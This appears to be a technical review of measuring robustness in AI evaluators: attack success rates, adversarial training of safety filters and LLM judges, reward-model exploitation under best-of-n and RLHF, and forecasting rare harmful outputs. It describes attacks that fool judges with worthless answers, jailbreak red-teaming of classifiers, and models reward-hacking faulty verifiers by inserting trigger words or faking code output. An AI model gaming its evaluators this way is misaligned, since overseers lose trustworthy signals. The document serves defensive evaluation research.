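$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx1-\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

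Across the 12 combinations, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Under the simpler method, a request with no successes in 100 attempts counted as impossible to break. In one case, the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%, while the Beta forecast was 89.4% and the simpler method's forecast was 77.2%.

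These results are impressive for a tenfold extrapolation, but they don't justify much longer ones. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by 6 points, and a safety claim based on a low forecast understates the risk. The Beta model also assumes that an attack eventually succeeds on every goal. If some goals are impossible for the attack, its success rate will level off and the forecast will be too high at very large budgets. In a statistical check, the Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 cases.

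The forecasts predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. For one attack on one model, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. That gap is far larger than the typical forecasting error, so a better judge would probably improve the estimate more than a better curve.

Fitted values of $a$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Ten times as many attempts would therefore reduce the surviving share by 29% at the lowest value and 96% at the highest. Because attacks improve at such different rates, their ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the prompt did worse than a specially trained attack at one attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts.

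Developers can also use the model in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach, say, 95% success. In three test cases, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts from the first 200, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Testing more goals usually improves the estimate more than making more attempts on each goal. In their simulation of a test with 10,000 attempts in total, 10 attempts on each of 1,000 goals gave the most precise estimate of $a$.

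### A stronger attack can only do better

A stronger attacker with the same access can run the tester's program first and then try other attacks. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the success rate that attacker would achieve, apart from sampling and grading errors.

The bound can be very loose. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training a small language model to write attacks. Training raised the model's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on goals similar to those in its training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on unfamiliar ones. On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the procedure for preparing prompts had altered the goal too much. A tester who saw only those zeros might overestimate the target's robustness.

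*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* makes a similar comparison for three large reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred a response that the grader considered worse. Human graders checked 50 pairs per method. By their judgments, two weaker attacks succeeded 13% to 24% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for an attacker trained for the purpose. Training that attacker required no secret access and took only about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

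The measured success rate again depended on the grader. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the trained attacker's success rate was 83% with human graders, 71% with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as the grader and 24% with Llama 405B. The researchers point out that bad responses designed to fool a reward model may also fool a language-model judge.

### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

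A fixed set of attacks is convenient for comparing evaluators that have not been trained on it. Once developers train on the set, or on attacks much like it, a low success rate mainly shows that the evaluator has learned those examples. An adaptive attack repeats its search after each change to the defence, so its success rate is better evidence about the remaining weaknesses.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language-model judges marked ten fixed responses correct, although none contained an answer. On one set of questions, the judges did so on average 51% of the time for the open model Qwen2.5-72B, 10% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude 4. The researchers then trained a smaller judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 worthless answers, keeping the ten test responses out of the training data. On the same questions, this judge marked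 the test responses correct practically 0% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the model it was based on.

Most of that improvement came from ordinary training, since a judge trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 0.1%. The adversarial examples mattered more on a broader set of questions, where they lowered the acceptance rate for one of the ten responses from 10.9% to 2.0%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for new responses of this kind. Zhao and colleagues' judge still accepted almost none of the original ten, but it accepted at least one of the new ones on 2% to 10% of questions. For another judge, Omni-Judge, the rate rose from nearly zero with the original ten to between 96% and 99.8% with the new ones on three of four question sets.

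These jumps partly reflect more attempts per question. For Llama-3.3-70B on one set of maths questions, Li and colleagues found a success rate of 99.9% when any of 936 new responses could succeed, compared with 68% for any of the ten original ones. Across the general-purpose judges they tested, the median success rate of a single new response was about 30%. More attempts can't explain the result for Omni-Judge, though. The original ten responses succeeded on 0.01% of the same maths questions, so even a hundred times as many responses of the same quality would succeed on only about 1%.

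The two papers also report different starting points for Omni-Judge. On what appears to be the same set of questions, Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted one of the ten responses 54% of the time, while Li and colleagues measured only 0.3% for all ten together. Differences in the judge's instructions might explain this. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges against 15 attacks and found that the set-up had large effects, and the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the effect of the prompt template alone at up to 40 percentage points. A measured success rate is therefore specific to the judge's exact prompt as well as its model.

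The survey also describes a test of PAI-Judge, a commercial product from Alibaba. PAI-Judge's defences stopped conventional attacks, so a benchmark of only those attacks would have rated it as robust. But a combined attack raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

### Before and after adversarial training

Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on their new responses, then tested it on responses from the same pool as the training examples and on 572 from a separate pool. They trained one version on examples sampled without regard to type and another on examples balanced across nine types.

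| Training method | Test responses | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Same pool as training | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Unbalanced | Separate pool | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| Balanced | Separate pool | 30.4% | 10.0% |

The unbalanced version looks completely successful against familiar attacks but brought no improvement on the separate pool. Varied training examples helped much more, and the attack success rate was still only 12.3% when Li and colleagues tested the balanced version on 3,954 newly discovered responses. That is progress, but an attacker who can try the whole pool would still break about one question in eight.

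These tests were severe because the attack response replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead attached the attack responses to genuine wrong answers, the rate was 58% for the original Omni-Judge and zero for Zhao and colleagues' judge.

They also searched for attacks by training another language model with reinforcement learning. A judge based on Qwen3-30B provided the reward, and the model in training received no list of known attacks. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on one maths dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into worthless answers that the judge accepted. None of the 20 runs with the retrained judge collapsed. This is a better test than any fixed list because the model could adapt to the judge, but ten runs without a collapse on a dataset are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 26%.

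The evidence for reward models is harder to compare. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but the researchers retrained their own smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. They did not retrain the three large models that had failed 79% to 100% of the time, so there are no failure rates after retraining to compare with those figures. They retrained the attacker in each round, so the test was adaptive, but only within one method, and Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one method may barely carry over to another. More encouragingly, language models trained with the improved reward models kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as before.

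Besides retraining, developers can defend against attacks by combining judges into a committee. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive search succeeded against individual judges up to 73.8% of the time, with 200 tests per model. Committees of five to seven models reduced its success rate to between 19% and 27%. An attacker who tuned the search to the committee itself could probably do better, so developers should test for this before relying on a committee.

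### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that other researchers usually can't correct this unless the original team kept detailed records. Testers should save the result of every attempt on every goal, so that they can publish a curve of success against budget, for example at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, instead of a single point. They should include the rate for plain repetition and clearly separate any forecast from measured results.

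The report should also state the aggregation rule, including whether one response had to work on many goals and whether the same judge both selected and scored responses. It should give the judge's false positive and false negative rates, measured against human labels, for each target and each attack. When the attack budget is large, people should check the responses that the judge accepted.

Testers should report whether the attacker saw only the evaluator's decisions, could also see its scores, or had its weights. They should also report whether the attacker could practise on the final version of the evaluator and how much compute the attacker's training took. If developers have already trained the evaluator on the attacks, testers should state this next to the success rate.

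Finally, the success rate needs a confidence interval based on the number of goals, because thousands of attempts on the same few goals add little information about other goals. With the recipe company's 200 goals, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 5 percentage points, so the drop in attack success from 42% to 38% after retraining could easily be chance.

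## Finding out why the measures disagree

Retraining the recipe filter seemed to double the time paid testers needed to break it, yet hardly changed the number of bad recipes it let through in ordinary use. Such a difference can be real, because attackers and ordinary users run into different failures, or it can be an artifact of the test. A few checks, most of them inexpensive, can usually distinguish the two.

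### A model with two regions

Suppose the failure set $F$ consists of separate regions, where a region is a group of inputs on which the evaluator fails for the same reason. Region $j$ has probability $p_j$ under ordinary inputs and takes an attacker $h_j$ hours to find on average. If the attacker finds each region at a constant rate, independently of the others, the residual failure rate and the expected time to the first find are

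$$p=\sum_j p_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/h_j}$$

The most common region therefore dominates the residual failure rate, and the region that is easiest to find dominates attacker effort.

Suppose the recipe filter has two such regions. Region A is an unusual but innocent way of describing an allergy. It comes up in one in 100,000 ordinary exchanges, and an attacker needs 1,000 hours to find it. Region B is an odd string of symbols that makes the filter approve anything. It comes up in one in a trillion ordinary exchanges, but an attacker finds it in half an hour.

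| Regions present | Residual failure rate | Average time to first find |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 in 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| B only | 1 in a trillion | 30 minutes |
| A only | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 hours |

Removing region A cuts the residual failure rate by a factor of ten million but doesn't change attacker effort, while removing region B multiplies attacker effort by 2,000 and barely changes the residual failure rate. An automated attack's chance of reaching each region depends on the attack, so its success rate could follow either measure or neither.

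The measures can disagree only up to a point, because an attacker who can recognise failures could draw ordinary inputs until one fails. At 100 inputs an hour, finding region A this way would take about 1,000 hours, while a program that tried a million an hour would need about six minutes. So if a fast attacker searches for a long time and finds nothing, that is evidence that the residual failure rate is low. But a filter with a tiny residual failure rate can still be easy to break.

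Adversarial training mostly removes regions like B, because attackers find those failures. Training on misses from random samples mostly removes regions like A. The model is crude, since retraining can shrink a region without removing it, or create a new one. But it explains how a developer can double the effort an attacker needs without helping ordinary users.

### Causes of disagreement and tests for them

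The first step is to check whether the measures disagree at all. After retraining, the recipe filter's misses fell from 10 to 9 and the testers' finds fell from 12 to 6. The 95% interval for the ratio of new to old is 0.32 to 2.5 for misses and 0.15 to 1.4 for finds. These intervals are consistent with both measures having halved and with neither having changed. The company needs more data before it looks for a deeper cause.

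If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the tester can check whether attackers rely on inputs that rarely occur in ordinary use by taking away the attackers' freedoms one at a time. Redwood's contractors could write both the prompt and the completion. The tester could have a second group write only the prompt and let the language model complete it, and limit a third group to choosing among real prompts. If attackers find failures much less often at one of these steps, the freedom removed there accounts for much of the disagreement. The Alignment Research Center adds that ordinary inputs may change after release, so testers should repeat the comparison on recent traffic.

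The two tests may also count failures of different severity. Graders who don't know where each failure came from should rate all of them on one scale, so that the tester can recompute both measures for severe failures alone. Ziegler and colleagues did a small version of this, in which one researcher rated ten attacks on each injury classifier from 1 to 10 without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The worst attack on the baseline mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. Attacks on the later classifiers were somewhat milder on average, so the time needed for an equally severe attack may have more than doubled, although one rater and ten attacks per classifier are weak evidence for this.

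A stricter threshold makes any filter harder to break, even without retraining. To rule this out as the reason a retrained filter is harder to break, a tester should compare it with the old version at the same false positive rate, ideally at several. Using the same numerical threshold isn't enough, because retraining can shift all the scores.

Adversarial training can also teach a classifier to recognise how attacks are written instead of what they describe. In Redwood's data, labellers found injuries in 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites but only 10% of the ordinary training stories, so style alone was a strong clue that a text contained an injury. One test is to attack the classifier with a method not used in training. Another is to write harmless text in the attackers' style and see whether the classifier rejects more of it than it did before adversarial training. A third is to reword the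 text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes a model whose gain in reward shrank by 43% once its responses were rephrased.

Finally, some finds are much more reusable than others. An attack that works on one recipe and an attack that works on every recipe each count as one find and may take equally long to discover, but the second could cause thousands of failures. Testers can measure this by trying each find on goals its discoverer never saw and reporting how often it works. They should also group finds by the fix that removes them, since ten finds removed by one fix probably belong to one region.

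### Two real disagreements

In the injury filter study, attack training doubled the time needed to find each failure but left the misses on ordinary stories at 2 of 2,447. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in time, because the 95% interval was 12 to 14 minutes before training and 24 to 29 minutes after it. The miss counts are much weaker evidence that the failure rate stayed the same, because if the two counts were independent, they would be compatible with a fourteenfold change in either direction. The comparison at looser thresholds is better evidence that the failure rate barely changed.

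A stricter threshold can't explain the doubling either, because the final classifier rejected slightly fewer harmless test snippets than the baseline did (24.5% against 25.5%).

The most likely explanation combines unusual inputs with a recognisable style. Contractors could write text that the language model would almost never produce, and dmz suspected that the classifier had become more likely to reject such text. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* suggests that more rounds of training could have helped. Once the classifier caught everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write failures that looked like ordinary stories. In the model, this would move attackers from regions like B towards regions like A. Redwood could have tested the style explanation directly, because it had about 2,000 harmless attack snippets outside its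 training set. A rise in the share that the classifier rejected would have supported dmz's suspicion.

The second case is Anthropic's exchange classifier and the two-stage filter that followed it. Both had about one high-risk find per 113,000 queries, but the reported discovery time was 100 hours for the first and 33 hours for the second. Cunningham and colleagues used both to protect the same model, Claude Opus 4, and they refused similar shares of live traffic (0.038% and 0.036%). The protected model and the threshold are therefore unlikely to explain why the two measures disagree.

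The reported hours aren't comparable because the 33 hours is an average over five attacks that met a lower standard. Even if they were comparable, a gap this large in this direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time under the constant-rate model. Both figures also leave out time spent on unsuccessful searches. If attackers sent 114 queries an hour, as they did against Anthropic's final filter, they spent about 1,000 hours in total for each attack they found against either of these two filters. There is no good evidence here that either filter is stronger. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both filters and log the hours of every attacker, including those who found nothing.

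### Selecting and training against the evaluator

So far, ordinary users or attackers have supplied the inputs. A developer can also use the evaluator's scores to choose outputs, and this can very efficiently select outputs that the evaluator scores wrongly.

In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose wrongly approved answers occur independently at rate $p$ and always receive the top scores. Selection then picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the $n$ is wrongly approved, which has probability

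$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in 100,000 and $n$ at 10,000, this is about 9.5%, roughly 9,500 times the rate without selection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly warns that a larger $n$ makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors.

The assumption about top scores matters a lot, because if bad answers only tie with good ones and the developer picks among the ties at random, the rate stays near one in 100,000. A tester therefore needs to record how many misses there are and how high they score.

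Training applies this kind of pressure over and over. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If a region starts with probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more reward than everything else, the ideal solution to this training problem gives the region a share of

$$\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

Region A would make up half of all outputs once $\Delta/\beta$ reached 11.5, and region B once it reached 27.6. Region B's failure is ten million times rarer than region A's, but it needs only 2.4 times as much pressure to reach the same share.

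Training can reinforce only what the model produces, and the model might never produce an output from a region as rare as B. We can't rely on this, because the model's behaviour changes during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that changes that make correct answers more likely can also favour wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### Does accuracy on ordinary data predict the result?

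Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, or verifier, scores each answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. It accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" in one experiment and any answer containing "python" in another.

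Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% after training with a sound verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With the "Certainly" error, the model mostly kept calculating correctly and put the word at the start. With the "python" error, it learned to write something resembling Python code and make up the output. Training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. One error pattern caused a collapse, while a similar pattern with a strictly higher error rate only stalled progress.

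The damage depended on two things, how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it to begin with. Random errors are much less harmful because the model can't learn to cause them. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, the average reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even with both error rates at 30%, right answers earn 0.4 more on average, so training still pushes in the right direction.

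*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results that fit this. The best score on unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. This small drop somewhat understates the effect of the errors, because the score was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Raising the rates from 5% to 30% removed about a fifth of the gain over that score. Most settings had only one run. Tolerance for errors also varies between models, and Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

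According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language-model verifiers for mathematics were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but were easier to exploit in training and produced worse results. A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers it checks. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

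Accuracy on ordinary data is still useful. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B checking its answers against a list of criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Among the criteria that the verifier newly marked as met during training, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

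Ordinary accuracy predicted which verifier would do better but understated the difference. On ordinary medical answers, the weaker verifier had about twice as many false positives as the stronger one. Over the training runs, which also covered science questions, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who graded without the list of criteria preferred the original model to the trained one, so the criteria had left out things that mattered.

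A better audit can improve the prediction. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate exactly which facts had caused each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient, which let the model pad its answers with irrelevant facts. After training with this verifier, the model's explanations received an average score of 0.940 from it, but their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised true quality to 0.871.

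Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short pilot run, predicted what kind of failure would follow, but did not reliably predict the size of the damage, which varied between replications. The test set had only 96 cases, but the approach is promising because it checks the direction of errors as well as their number.

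Differences in selection strength seem to explain much of the conflict in the evidence on reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they picked from 16 candidates. An error that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear among 16 candidates only 0.016% of the time, so a benchmark can miss it and still predict the quality of the picked answers well. The same error could matter a great deal when a model picks from 10,000 candidates.

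Benchmark scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, a low score was some indication of poor results, but all the reasonably good models did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers barely helped, though, apparently because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, reports weak rank correlations even for its own benchmark, 0.26 for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These correlations seem to be based on only about six models, so they are very rough.

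### Checking the outputs after training

A rising reward can hide a fall in quality. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $e$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct outputs is $a(1-e)$, which falls whenever

$$a\,\dot e>(1-e)\,\dot a$$

where the dots mean rates of change. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. Correct outputs then fall from 54% to 48%, although the reward has gone up by a third.

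Moya and colleagues prove that, without extra information about correctness, a developer can't tell from the training record whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Two tasks could have identical verifier decisions even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training would produce the same records for both, so no analysis of the records could tell them apart. The developer has to obtain independent labels for some of the accepted outputs.

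*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that a calibration from before training holds only while new outputs come from the same pool as the old ones, so it can't be relied on once training changes the pool. The survey recommends scoring the trained system with verifiers that played no part in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. For best-of-$n$ selection, a developer can increase $n$ in steps and have independent graders check the chosen outputs at each step. The results then support conclusions only up to the largest $n$ tested.

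### Matching the measure to the use

For random traffic, the decision should be based on the residual failure rate, the number of outputs and the harm from each failure. Most of the recipe company's customers don't want to get nuts past its filter. The retrained filter still misses about 9 bad recipes per 100,000 exchanges, and the extra hours testers needed to get past it don't make those customers any safer.

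To defend against deliberate attackers, the developer needs to know how much effort the most capable attackers it expects would need to find a weakness, and how often automated attacks succeed at a budget those attackers could match. Random samples are almost irrelevant here because attackers go straight to regions like B. The damage from each weakness they find depends on how much it can be reused and how long it takes to fix.

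If the evaluator will provide a training signal, neither its residual failure rate before training nor the hours a person needs to fool it is enough. Of the three measures, the success rate of an automated attacker that learns from the evaluator's scores is the closest substitute for checking the trained model's own outputs, because the attacker behaves much as the model will. The final check should still be on those outputs. If the recipe company used its filter's scores to choose the best of every 1,000 recipes, and the bad recipes that the filter missed received top scores, about 8.6% of the chosen recipes would be bad.

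### Ranking evaluators by one number

Buyers and developers eventually have to choose one evaluator, and a single measure makes that easier. If they choose the measure in advance, nobody can later advertise whichever one improved. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly ranked their filters by finds per thousand queries, but on that measure the exchange classifier and the two-stage filter differ by less than 1% (0.00885 against 0.00878), and these rates come from only two and five finds. A ranking without uncertainty intervals would put one filter above the other without enough evidence that they differ.

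More data can't fix the deeper problem, which is that neither measure accounts for how often attackers will exploit a failure region. Suppose one evaluator has only region A and another has only region B. In a billion ordinary outputs, the first would fail about 10,000 times and the second almost certainly never. But attackers could find B in half an hour, and if they used B more than 10,000 times over the same period, the second evaluator would let through more bad outputs. It would still have the lower residual failure rate, and the first would still take more effort to attack.

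A more defensible single number is the expected harm in one product over one period:

$$H=\sum_j\left(Np_j+a_j\right)c_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary outputs, $a_j$ is the number of times attackers would use region $j$, and $c_j$ is the harm from each failure. The developer can estimate the common $p_j$ by sampling, but mostly has to guess $a_j$ from other people's motives and how quickly the developer would respond. It is better to calculate the ranking under several plausible guesses and publish the separate measures without a ranking if the order changes.

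## Forecasting rarer failures from sampled outputs

Random sampling can measure the common failure regions, but a region that comes up once in a billion inputs will almost never appear in a sample of practical size. Low probability estimation covers methods for estimating the chance of events this rare. Some need only a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to them. These methods either sample failures more often than they would normally occur and correct for the bias, or extrapolate from inputs that come close to failing.

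### Splitting one rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as a chain of likelier steps. One in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, and one in ten is easy to measure. The method needs a score $g(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches 0 when the model fails. With levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$,

$$P(g(x)\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\bigl(g(x)\ge L_k\mid g(x)\ge L_{k-1}\bigr)$$

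The usual algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 ordinary inputs and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps. Undo any step that drops it below the level, and accept the others at rates that keep the collection representative of ordinary inputs above that level (the Metropolis–Hastings rule).
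5. Score the new collection and return to step 2. Stop when the level reaches 0, then multiply the fractions that survived each round.

With 1,000 small steps per copy, estimating a failure probability of one in a billion takes about 80 million runs of the model. If the copies in each round were fully independent, the relative variance would be roughly $9\times0.9/(0.1\times10{,}000)=0.0081$, which gives a relative standard error of 9%. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision. In practice the copies stay somewhat correlated, so the error is larger.

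Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, in work on particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. One test checked 500 properties of a tiny network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property, while plain sampling took 3 minutes and missed 8 even with 10 billion samples. For the other 328 properties, the basic algorithm would never have stopped, so Webb and colleagues ended the run and reported zero once the running estimate fell below a chosen floor.

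The algorithm can also report zero because the score didn't guide its search towards the failures. This could happen with the recipe filter's region B, the string of symbols that makes it approve anything, if half the string has no effect on the score. The algorithm would then discard inputs containing half the string as readily as any others, and would probably never find the whole string. If most failures were of this kind, the estimate would be far too low, with no warning in the output.

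Small steps are also harder to define for text than for images. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cuts a generated story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. It combines these moves with reweighting, not levels, to estimate how often a very small story-writing model produces hard-to-read text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a network's internal activations rather than to text, partly because importance sampling over word sequences often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero.

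### Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues start from an ordinary evaluation set and look at how close each query came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one if someone sends it again. The elicitation probability of a query $x$ is the chance that one sampled output $o$ shows the behaviour $B$:

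$$e(x)=P_{o\sim M(x)}\bigl(B(o)=1\bigr)$$

Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion will both look safe in a test that samples one answer from each, but the first is much more likely to fail. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries. A test of $m$ queries can measure $Q(n)$ only up to about $n=m$, so values for larger $n$ have to be forecast.

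To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi(x)=-\ln\bigl(-\ln e(x)\bigr)$$

and assume that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a score $t$ falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\psi(x)>t)\approx at+b,\qquad a<0$$

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has such a tail. But the argument for choosing the Gumbel is a loose analogy with how training losses fall as compute grows, so the line is a hypothesis to test.

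They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to $1/n$ and undoing the transformation gives a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Because $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has fallen from 6 to 4, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in $n$.

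| Share of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Errors in the measured points have a larger effect on more distant forecasts. If the top 0.1% had reached two in 10,000 instead of one, the last forecast would have been 3.9%. The formula also has no ceiling below 100%. It predicts that one query in a billion would succeed about 45% of the time, which will be too high if some safeguard caps the risk below that level.

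When each query gets one answer, the residual failure rate is the average of $e(x)$ over all queries. In this example it is about 1.3 in a million, and roughly 92% of that comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would therefore contain few of those that cause most failures, even if the tester measured every elicitation probability in it perfectly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

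Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries instead of a line to the top ten.

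| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method usually works reasonably well but is sometimes very inaccurate. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, but this applies only to forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900.

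Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when very few or none in the evaluation set did. Forecasts from single evaluation sets were off by about 0.8 powers of ten on average, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. Averaging forecasts over many evaluation sets halved the line's error, which means that much of the error came from which queries happened to be in each set.

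A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so a specific sentence is a narrow target. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the evaluation set. This is encouraging, although the elicitation probabilities were much higher in this test, which left less room for error.

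### Measuring one query's risk with fewer samples

Sampling hundreds of answers to every query is expensive, and 500 answers usually show nothing if the elicitation probability is one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an unsafe copy of the model instead and correct for the change. This is importance sampling. If the original model gives answer $o$ to query $x$ with probability $M(o\mid x)$ and the unsafe copy with probability $U(o\mid x)$, the estimate from $k$ answers is

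$$\hat e(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{M(o_i\mid x)}{U(o_i\mid x)}\,B(o_i)$$

Suppose 300 of 500 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful, and the original model is on average 1/6,000 as likely to give them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then $(300/500) \times (1/6{,}000)$, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

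To make the unsafe copy, Angell and colleagues find the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it as the model writes. Removing too much makes the estimate noisy, because the copy then gives harmful answers that the original would practically never give. They therefore blend the two models' word probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries.

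The researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the unsafe copy gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

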